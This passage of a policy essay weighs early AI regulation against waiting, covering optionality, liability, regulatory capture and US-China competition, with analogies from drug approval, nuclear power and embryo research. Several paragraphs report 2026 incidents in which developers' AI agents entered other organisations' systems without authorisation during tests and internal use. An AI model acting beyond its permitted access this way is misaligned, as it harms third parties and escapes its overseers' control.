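It is less clear what a longer horizon means in practice. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with OpenAI's data on its own employees' work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, an extrapolation based on METR's measure gave a length of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes for real tasks.

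Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, although the newest models did much better than those from a year earlier.

The factor of 32 is therefore a poor measure of how much more dangerous or useful AI would become. But a rule written for today's models would probably first apply to considerably different ones, and even the sixfold growth of the slower trend would be a large change. This strengthens the case for building institutions early. It also counts against writing detailed technical limits into a statute, which is a problem for anyone who wants strict rules now.

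In *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, published in October 2024, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months. It warned that delay could lead to hasty rules that held back progress without preventing harm. The period ended in April 2026, the month *Radical Optionality* appeared. By then the EU, California and New York had enacted disclosure duties, but Congress had passed no comparable law for frontier models. Governments could still legislate after that, as Illinois did when it passed its audit law in July. Anthropic set no test for when it would be too late, so later events can't show whether eighteen months was the right figure.

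### Can a government keep its options open for too long?

Winter and Bullock consider four objections to their strategy. One is that officials with new powers may look for excuses to use them, so the strategy relies on oversight by elected politicians and avoids measures that are easy to abuse. Another is that agencies that can change rules quickly may be less accountable to voters, so Winter and Bullock would limit how much authority a legislature delegates. They also think an improvised government takeover of AI would be far less democratic.

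Another fear is that a government will use its expertise against political enemies. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list and suggest allowing governments to use only AI systems that follow the law. The last objection is that private oversight would be enough. Winter and Bullock answer that private regulators would still need a competent public office to license or supervise them, and that an industry group has no legal authority over a company that ignores its standards.

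The list leaves out emergency powers, so little on it besides rules with built-in triggers would let officials stop a dangerous model. Even a well-staffed office might have to ask a legislature for the power to act.

The essay also leaves open when to regulate. Winter and Bullock would act once the need becomes clear, but concede that people may disagree about when that is. One reader of Bullock's July article called this the harder problem. The evidence dilemma also applies here, because even a well-informed agency may have ambiguous test results and face a developer that disputes them. Another reader doubted that US agencies could build the necessary expertise at all after a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

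### The case for limits now

Supporters of early limits warn that if we wait for clear evidence, a dangerous model may already exist by the time anyone recognises what it can do. The Centre for Future Generations points out that a developer could create a dangerous model by accident, or on purpose to study safety, and learn how dangerous it is only from internal tests. The model could then leak even if the company never released it. Future agents may also keep learning after release, so earlier test results may no longer apply to them.

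The Centre also blames competition for shortcuts in safety. It cites Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018, which happened after engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried the car would seem too cautious compared with its competitors. A developer that wants to be more careful may fear losing customers to a less careful one. A limit that binds every company removes some of that pressure, at least within one country.

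In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents acted on other organisations' systems in unintended ways, which made these worries more concrete. Several cases happened during tests or internal use, so a rule that applied only to public release would not have covered them. Some affected organisations learned of the incidents only months later. Supporters of limits can cite these incidents as evidence that even leading developers do not fully control their systems.

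The known direct damage was mostly limited, however, and supporters of optionality can argue that the incidents gave officials specific failures to study and a reason to improve reporting before something worse happened. But the first serious failure may not be small enough to learn from.

Defining which systems are too risky to build, as the Centre wants, would be hard. One proposal it mentions would regulate agents that plan over long periods. Regulators would have to distinguish these from ordinary coding agents, which can already complete tasks that take a person a day or more. The Centre also demands safety guarantees before development, but Winter and Bullock object that if developers had to prove in advance that a system was harmless, nobody could develop transformative AI for the foreseeable future.

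They also doubt that limits in democracies would reduce the worldwide risk, because research would continue in authoritarian states. To address this, the Centre proposes that countries cooperate on AI development, which could also reduce the pressure to race. Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier AI development is unrealistic in the near future, but an agreement on a few especially dangerous systems would require much less of governments.

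Some supporters of precaution argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so catastrophe is possible whether or not society develops it. Their reply is a strong argument against banning all advanced AI, but a weaker one against a narrow limit that stops one dangerous kind of system and leaves most of the medical and scientific benefits available.

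Bullock accepts that people who are confident in strict regulation can reasonably find optionality insufficient. They could still support most of its measures, since a ban also needs inspectors, reliable reports and secure weights. The harder disagreement is over what should happen while the evidence is unclear. Optionality usually lets a developer continue until the government has a good reason to intervene, while the strictest limits require the developer to wait until it can show that continuing is safe.

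## What is the case for waiting?

Most people who argue for waiting would keep existing laws against fraud and dangerous products, and several would make developers report what they find in their models. They object to limits on building or releasing models that are aimed at harms that have not happened yet. Some object on grounds of liberty or cost, while others doubt that any one country can control the technology.

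### Who has to prove what?

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours limited government, has made the best-known version of the argument. His book *Permissionless Innovation*, published by the Mercatus Center, contrasts the precautionary principle with permissionless innovation. The precautionary principle, as he defines it, curtails or disallows an innovation until its developers prove that it will cause no harm. Permissionless innovation lets people experiment by default and deals with problems later. Thierer makes an exception where someone has a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, and in an interview with Meyer he gave a new drug as an example. The precautionary principle would require the company that built Heron to show that the model is safe, whereas Thierer would require the government to show that it is dangerous.

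His main argument is that technology improves through trial and error. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* quotes him as saying that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and cars, which became safer only because people learned from failures. Gans's model of learning through use supports this reasoning, though in the model the case for speed is strongest when society can withdraw the technology afterwards.

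Thierer's exception depends on what counts as a compelling case. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, a 2017 post on Technology Liberation Front, he conceded that neither camp has a widely shared definition of technological harm, and that the precautionary principle is often less rigid than its critics suggest. When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on the default. In 2025, some developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices build biological weapons. Thierer's default would let them release such a model, while a drug regulator's would make them wait.

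He does want Congress to act, however. In May 2025, Thierer's testimony on *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* warned that a "Brussels Effect" of European rules and a "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates could squeeze US developers. That September, *AI at a Crossroads* (Thierer 2025) urged Congress to act promptly on a national approach. He objects to heavy restrictions, such as a 2026 bill to ban superintelligent AI, which he and Nicholas Thielman attacked in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). The Cato Institute's Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, similarly hopes for a light federal law, because the president would probably veto a heavy one.

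### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar position for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that policymakers should prepare society to absorb harm from AI and should reject attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

They distrust any policy that depends on the probability of a catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no comparable record or precise model, so forecasters give personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a serious objection to a strict rule that is justified only if control will probably prove necessary. It is a weaker objection to building capacity, because that was the cheapest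 choice over a wide range of probabilities in the earlier worked example.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say this principle, more than self-interest, motivated many scholars who opposed California's SB 1047. But people who never agreed to bear the risks of a new model can make a similar complaint against a state that allows its release. The principle works best as a reason to start with measures that both the people facing restrictions and the people facing risks can accept.

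Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Each of these measures also has support from Winter and Bullock, Casper and colleagues, or both. The dispute is over nonproliferation, Narayanan and Kapoor's term for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on open weights.

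In a follow-up essay of May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they list three features that make a policy "extraordinary" and therefore harder to justify:

- It restricts activity because of anticipated harms, before anyone has demonstrated them.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
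- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

Advocates of waiting expect early intervention to buy little time, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict open weights, and perhaps customers' access to closed models, and then do the same for the next powerful technology. They ask supporters of intervention where the restrictions would stop.

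Their alternative is resilience, which means reducing the damage from attacks, whatever their source. Cybersecurity is their main example. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, but defenders adopted them too and often had better access to the systems being tested. To guard against biological weapons, suppliers could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully and track dangerous materials. These steps would help even if the attacker didn't use AI.

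Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and that early computer worms did great damage before defences caught up. Hospitals, schools and power grids are still poorly defended. A delay of a few months is valuable if defenders use it, and Kapoor and Narayanan rate voluntary testing before release as a mild measure for that reason. They also admit that the US government has a poor record on resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Anyone who opposes limits because resilience is better therefore has to explain what should happen if governments don't pay for it.

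They are less worried about AI that acts against its users' wishes. In their example, a robot sent to get paperclips quickly might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. The incidents of 2026 only partly fit this account. Developers did find the faults before the agents caused a catastrophe, but some of those agents had already entered other organisations' systems during tests. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens argues that the two authors are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs, but that it matters more whether AI will change human life more than any earlier technology.

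### Do early rules aim at the wrong target?

In mid-2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, welcomed the vote but doubted that anyone knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively. His *A Moving Target* describes how the EU's AI Act repeatedly fell behind the technology. Legislators first wrote rules for finished systems. When general-purpose models became dominant, legislators added duties based partly on the computing power used in training. Developers then found that models performed better if they computed for longer while answering, and a training threshold does not measure that computation. Officials had to adjust again through a code of practice. Leicht thinks SB 1047's thresholds would have had the same problem.

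Leicht considers two ways around the problem. The first is transparency duties, which work for almost any kind of AI. He supports them, but he thinks they do too little about the dangers their supporters describe. The second is a law that takes effect only when AI reaches a stated level. Companies won't know when the law applies if the trigger is vague, but if it is a precise test, a developer can train a model to score low on it. Winter and Bullock's plan faces this difficulty because it includes rules with triggers.

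The history of the AI Act can also be read more favourably, since officials did adapt it. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed experts on European AI policy about what would keep the Act up to date. About 84% said it was important that the enforcement authorities have enough resources, while 61% said the same of a definition of AI that does not depend on a particular technology. If they are right, bad early drafting matters less when the regulator has competent staff.

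Early rules can also be loosened or removed later. Ojanen and colleagues note that the European Commission proposed loosening its digital laws in 2025 in response to international competition. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that courts and officials eventually rolled back US restrictions on encryption software. In neither case did companies recover what they had spent on compliance or the products they had given up in the meantime.

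### Can courts do the work after harm occurs?

Liability is the main alternative to setting rules in advance. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, and the government doesn't need to know which precautions are best. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell found that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than officials do. It also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts act only when someone has suffered harm. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm or might escape a lawsuit.

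A simplified version of his argument compares two costs. Let x be what a company spends on precautions, p(x) the probability of harm at that level of spending, and h the size of the harm. Let y be the most the company can pay, and q the chance that victims sue successfully.

Cost to society = x + p(x) × h

Cost to the company = x + q × p(x) × min(h, y)

A company's expected damages equal the expected harm only if the company can pay in full and victims always win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $20 million precaution cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The company should take it, because it saves society $50 million on average. But a company with only $1 billion would save just $5 million in expected damages, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution. A company that could pay in full would also skip it if victims had only a 30% chance of winning,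 because it would then save only $15 million.

Leading AI developers can pay more than most defendants. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). At an assumed $10 million per death, that would cover about 96,500 deaths, but the company wouldn't keep its value after such a disaster. Liability can therefore give a large developer good reasons to prevent ordinary accidents, but much weaker ones to prevent a pandemic. A small company that publishes open weights may have almost nothing to lose by comparison.

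Proving liability is also difficult. If a criminal retrains a downloaded model and uses it in an attack, a court must decide how much of the harm the original developer caused. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uncertainty about causation limits liability, and add that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful development. Leicht thinks courts will find it harder to assign responsibility for agents than for ordinary products. California's 2026 suit against OpenAI over its agents' attack on another company will test some of these questions.

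Developers know more than officials, which Shavell counted in favour of liability, but the prospect of a lawsuit also gives them a reason not to write down what they know, as Casper and colleagues observed. Shavell himself concluded that society often needs both liability and regulation. For AI, a duty to keep records would make lawsuits easier to decide, so people who prefer liability have a reason to support at least that rule.

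### Who can afford to comply?

David Sacks, an investor who was the Trump administration's AI czar and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks that AI companies ask for regulation because it protects them. He has accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. The fear is that Anthropic wants rules that it can follow easily but its smaller competitors can't.

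A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose a safety report costs $2 million for any company. For Anthropic, which in August 2026 was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.003% of sales. For a company with sales of $20 million, it is 10%. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks returned to this point at the end of November. He argued that big labs can spread such costs over a single model family, whereas other businesses use many small custom models.

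Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in August that the company tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and help smaller ones. According to Kahn, he pointed out that many of the measures Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. Such exemptions remove most of the fixed-cost problem as long as the threshold stays at the right level. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced a post in which Sacks criticised a draft bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. He said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, but that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, which puts him closer to Amodei on that point than their language suggests.

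An exemption for small models would include those that people can download and alter, which VandeHei and Allen note have long worried safety advocates. A ban on open weights would cover these models, but it would also hurt small companies that build on free models, no matter how much paperwork those companies were spared. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related argument that nonproliferation concentrates the market.

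Some supporters of regulation also distrust the companies' motives. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants government to regulate AI but not to let Anthropic and OpenAI design the regulation. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) points to possible hypocrisy on both sides, because Sacks and some of his White House colleagues come from wealthy Silicon Valley circles, while Anthropic raises billions to build the technology it calls frightening. Motives are a reason to read a proposal closely, but they don't settle whether a particular rule would exclude competitors.

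Kahn compares AI companies with restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small ones do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is fair for modest duties but weaker for approval before release, because a restaurant with an inspection certificate doesn't need permission for each new dish. Sacks fears that what he calls a "DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences, would create long queues of models waiting for tests.

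### What has regulation cost innovation?

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. The researchers found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

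Many of the missing apps would have attracted few users, so a simple count could exaggerate the loss. But nobody can reliably predict which app will succeed, so fewer attempts also mean fewer successes. To estimate the loss, the researchers modeled how developers decide to enter the market and how consumers choose apps. They estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

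This is good evidence that a broad rule can discourage small developers. But the privacy law applied to apps with European users wherever their developers lived, so it is hard to find comparable apps that were unaffected. Other changes to the store around the same time could also distort the result, and the study leaves out the value of the privacy people gained. Its relevance to AI depends on which developers a rule covers. The privacy law reached hobbyists with a single app, while disclosure laws for frontier models cover a handful of rich companies. A licence for every AI model would be much closer to the privacy law.

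The evidence on European AI rules is mostly opinion. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts to a two-round survey in mid-2024, and 29 took part. In the first round, ten of 22 respondents thought it unlikely that the EU's approach would hinder innovation and drive companies, investors and workers elsewhere. Four thought it likely and the rest were neutral. Only two of the 22 came from industry, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models did not begin to apply until a year later, so the result is weak evidence of how much harm those duties have done.

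The same group supported one premise of the case for waiting more than its conclusion. In the first round, 81% expected that over the next ten years AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up. But 80% of those who answered in the second round opposed continuing to rely on industry to regulate itself.

Any figure for lost innovation also needs to be compared with the harm a rule prevents. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, fear that strict rules would shut down valuable uses such as scientific research without stopping malicious ones. A criminal with a downloaded model can ignore a licensing law that a university obeys. Criminals are much less able to get around rules that apply before release, while the developer still has the only copy.

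### Can any one country control development?

Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former US under secretary for science, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring, medicine or policing. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that the development of more capable models is a different matter, for three reasons:

1. **Inspectors have little to find.** Nuclear weapons require special materials and large plants. AI training uses commercial chips and published methods, and anyone can copy the result in seconds.
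2. **Countries act in their own interest.** They tend to keep agreements while compliance is cheap and abandon them when it isn't. AI also brings military advantages, so Koonin expects even more cheating than in climate agreements.
3. **People want the benefits.** Limits on AI could delay better diagnoses, new drugs and higher crop yields, and voters would not accept that indefinitely.

He therefore opposes requiring approval before release. He would have US developers document their models' abilities, test results and incidents, and give a government body confidential access. Like a bank examiner, that body could require changes before a problem became a crisis. This goes further than a wait-and-see policy, and much of it resembles what Winter and Bullock propose.

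Koonin overstates how easy frontier AI is to hide. He writes that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks like weather forecasting from the outside. But training a frontier model takes a site large enough for authorities to find, even if they can't tell what is running there. His argument is stronger for later models that match a frontier model's results, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to do so.

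He also warns that a laboratory unhappy with supervision could move abroad or publish its model weights. A laboratory that moved would still have to follow rules, like the EU's, that apply to anyone who sells in a market. Publishing the weights is the more serious threat because no later rule could undo it.

### Would restraint hand the lead to someone else?

Koonin calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication". Sacks likewise says that a US agency would handicap the country against China, which would not accept the same constraints. In April 2025, after DeepSeek released its advanced reasoning model, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that China had caught up. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) extends the argument to open-weight models, warning that American fear of them gives China an advantage.

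China had not caught up with the United States in computing power by late 2026. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This comparison covers only two sites, but Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, the leading US designer.

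The gap between models is much smaller. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available abilities lag the frontier by a few months at most. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight field in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). More computing power helps the United States build the best models first, but it hasn't kept others far behind.

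Because the lead is so short, the kind of restraint matters a great deal. A disclosure law takes staff time but need not delay a model. A rule that delays only public release costs the developer sales, but its researchers can keep working. Such a rule might even slow competitors that train their models on the answers of released ones. A pause in development would do more to shrink the lead. In November 2026 Amodei suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. If the US lead is six months, rivals don't pause, and American researchers make no progress while they wait, two 90-day pauses or three 60-day pauses would use up the lead. Repeated delays do add up, though these assumptions are harsh, because a company could do other research during a pause.

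China is willing to regulate AI, contrary to the claim that it would accept no constraints. Kahn points out that it already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. In November 2026 its economic planning agency also promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, as the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. However, labelling rules do little to slow the training of frontier models, and the promised standards do not yet constrain developers, so this evidence does not show that China would match an American pause.

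An international agreement could reduce the disadvantage of acting alone. Koonin thinks a comprehensive treaty would fail but supports narrow ones, for example against AI systems that design biological weapons or attack the command of nuclear forces. In another Hoover Institution paper, the historian Niall Ferguson goes further and calls for arms control between the United States and China.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", a broader set of principles that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the prime minister's call for a global pact.

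The Compact would require less of governments than a pause would, so it is more likely to meet Koonin's test that countries keep promises when compliance requires little sacrifice. If countries disclosed incidents, one could also learn of a fault that another had already found. But someone would still have to check what each government reported, and principles alone would not stop a company from training a dangerous model. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain may wait for other countries before binding its own developers.

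## What happened when other technologies were controlled early or late?

Supporters of strict AI control cite the regulation of medicines, and some want an AI regulator modelled on drug approval. Those who would rather wait to regulate cite nuclear power as a warning and the early internet as a success. These cases, and two from biology, differ in when control began and how much legal force it had, and specialists still argue about most of them.

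### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the US debate, recounts that nobody knew for certain whether the altered organisms could endanger public health. Many of the researchers were biochemists, who had less experience managing biological risks than microbiologists did, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*.

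In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and other leading biologists published a letter asking their colleagues to suspend two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as putting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-copying DNA, and the second as joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. Individual researchers organised the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The participants partly lifted the moratorium and agreed that researchers should design containment into each experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

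The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines bound researchers who took NIH money, but not private companies. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* reports that other federal agencies also adopted them and that they influenced industry. As scientists learned more about the risks, the NIH relaxed the rules, exempted some experiments and handed much of the administration to others. A revision in December 1978, less than five years after the moratorium, suggested that the burden of proof should now fall on anyone who wanted special precautions.

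The scientific community that did the research also helped loosen the rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how European scientific bodies and the NIH coordinated their efforts to relax them. These scientists had an interest in the result, but they also knew the most about the risks. No epidemic followed, which could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was small from the start.

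Asilomar's laboratory containment rules also addressed only part of the public's concern. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces fears of redesigned human beings back to debates in the 1960s, before recombinant DNA techniques existed, and the rules did not deal with those fears.

### Human embryo research in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, which showed that embryos could survive for a time outside the body. In 1982, Britain set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. According to *The beginning of becoming a human*, the committee asked up to what stage of development people could justifiably destroy an embryo. It declined to say when a person's life begins.

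The committee's 1984 report set the limit at 14 days, about when an early structure called the primitive streak appears. After this structure forms, an embryo can no longer become twins. *Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts* notes that the committee relied on the expected benefits of research and on advice from the embryologist Anne McLaren. A US government board had proposed the same limit in 1979.

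In 1990, the UK Parliament made it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days, as *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* explains. Clinics also need a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, and researchers need one for each project.

The Act required approval in advance and was backed by criminal law, yet for decades its 14-day limit barely restricted researchers. Keeping embryos alive at all was still difficult when the rule was new, and *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* notes that two weeks seemed like more than enough time. The Act came 12 years after the first IVF birth, so it was late for fertility clinics but early for research on older embryos.

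The system also covered a technique that nobody had foreseen in 1990. When a London researcher applied in 2015 to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos, the authority could consider the application under the existing Act, according to *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats debate*.

The dispute now is over whether the limit still serves its purpose. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* reports that almost every country that specifically permits embryo research uses some version of it. The limit was easy to accept while it marked a change in the embryo that laboratories could not grow embryos long enough to reach. Scientists are asking for a different limit now that this one may stop research they could otherwise do.

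### Medicines in the United States

US drug law followed disasters. A bill to strengthen it had been in Congress for five years when, in 1937, a Tennessee company sold a new antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The law had not required the company to test the medicine for toxicity, and *Elixirs, diluents* reports that it killed 105 patients. *Part II*, a chapter of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) own history, explains that the 1938 Act then required manufacturers to show the agency that a drug was safe before they sold it.

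In practice, the 1938 Act let the FDA block drugs. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. This power kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused an application filed in September 1960 because the company supplied too little evidence. A year later, foreign officials linked the drug to severe birth defects, and doctors eventually found thousands of cases around the world.

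However, the law exempted drugs still under investigation. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that the company had distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to 1,200 US doctors, who had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Nearly 20,000 people received it, and the FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects in the United States. The rule about sales did not protect these patients, just as a rule that covers only public release would not apply to a developer's internal use of an AI model.

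Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating high drug prices since 1959, but his bill lacked enough support in the Senate until the thalidomide tragedy. Congress then passed a revised version that dropped most of the measures on price competition, as *Orphans in the Market* recounts. The 1962 law required proof that a drug was effective in addition to proof that it was safe. It also gave the FDA control over trials and ended automatic clearance by requiring the agency to approve each drug.

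An article from the Cato Institute (2024) cites drug researchers who think the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide even under the 1962 rules. They may be right about the approval, but the new supervision of trials would still have made it harder to hand out millions of tablets so casually.

### What did drug approval cost?

In the best-known estimate, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

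To estimate what would have happened without the law, he built a model in which companies develop new drugs in response to the expected size of the market. He fitted it to data from before the law, and it predicted about 41 new entities a year afterwards. He therefore attributed the whole decline to the 1962 law. A comparison with Britain supported this conclusion, since the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new entities as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

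Peltzman then estimated the effect on consumers. In Seidman's summary, they saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million because competition was weaker. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year, which Peltzman compared to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases.

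The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had started before the law, but Peltzman's model already accounted for that earlier fall. The agency also said that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed fairly stable for 22 years. This was a better argument, because patients lose little if companies stop launching minor drugs. Peltzman answered that the FDA's definition of "important" was subjective, and that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a significant change.

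Peltzman's measure of value is also questionable. He judged drugs by what the market paid for them, but doctors choose the drugs that patients pay for, and much of what doctors know about those drugs comes from the manufacturers. He concluded that people had wasted little money on ineffective drugs before 1962, while the FDA's later review found that about a third of the new drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 did not work. Both findings can be true only if the ineffective drugs sold poorly.

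William Wardell, a pharmacologist, had more success with the FDA because he named particular drugs. He compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that American patients had, on balance, lost from their government's caution. The FDA had approved no new heart and circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, and its staff blamed this on one official who distrusted drug companies. By 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau had retracted its earlier statements that Americans were missing nothing important. Wardell wanted to keep the approval requirement but release drugs earlier and monitor them closely afterwards.

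Politics partly explains the delays. An FDA commissioner complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency should not have approved, but never one on its failure to approve a drug. People injured by a drug can testify, but nobody can identify the patients whom an unapproved drug would have saved.

The paperwork grew too. The company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one drug in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Later laws were meant to speed up approval. From 1992 companies paid fees to fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency developed faster routes for some medicines. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that over half of products used a faster route or a special designation. Congress kept the approval requirement but took decades to make it much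 more flexible.

### Nuclear power

Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start because they had developed it as a weapon. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a monopoly. From 1954 companies could build and run reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, which also had to promote the industry. Officials knew what a bomb could do but had no experience of commercial power stations.

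US nuclear reactors cost far more to build than planned. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of plants begun after 1970 that found an average overrun of 241%, excluding interest. There is disagreement over how much of the increase regulation caused.

The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulators for two jumps in the cost of nuclear plants, each after a major change in the rules. In 1971 a court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant made reactor licensing subject to a broad new environmental law, and licensing stopped for two years. Reactors completed after the resulting changes took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators imposed hundreds of new requirements. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear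 power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that plants under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of plants finished before it. The Institute considers this out of proportion, because people living near the plant received an average radiation dose about one sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) argue that the original study used data selectively and left out interest. That omission is a serious flaw in a study of reactor costs, but it does not weaken the case against the regulators, since interest payments would make long delays look even more expensive.

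Engineering studies point to a wider range of causes. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The government database they used lists new safety rules and constant redesign among the causes, so poor management may not explain the whole increase. They also studied the containment building, the airtight shell around a reactor, from 1976 to 2017. Direct interference by safety staff in construction accounted for about 30% of the increase in its cost. The building's direct costs were only 3–4% of a plant's total, so this result may not apply to the rest of the plant.

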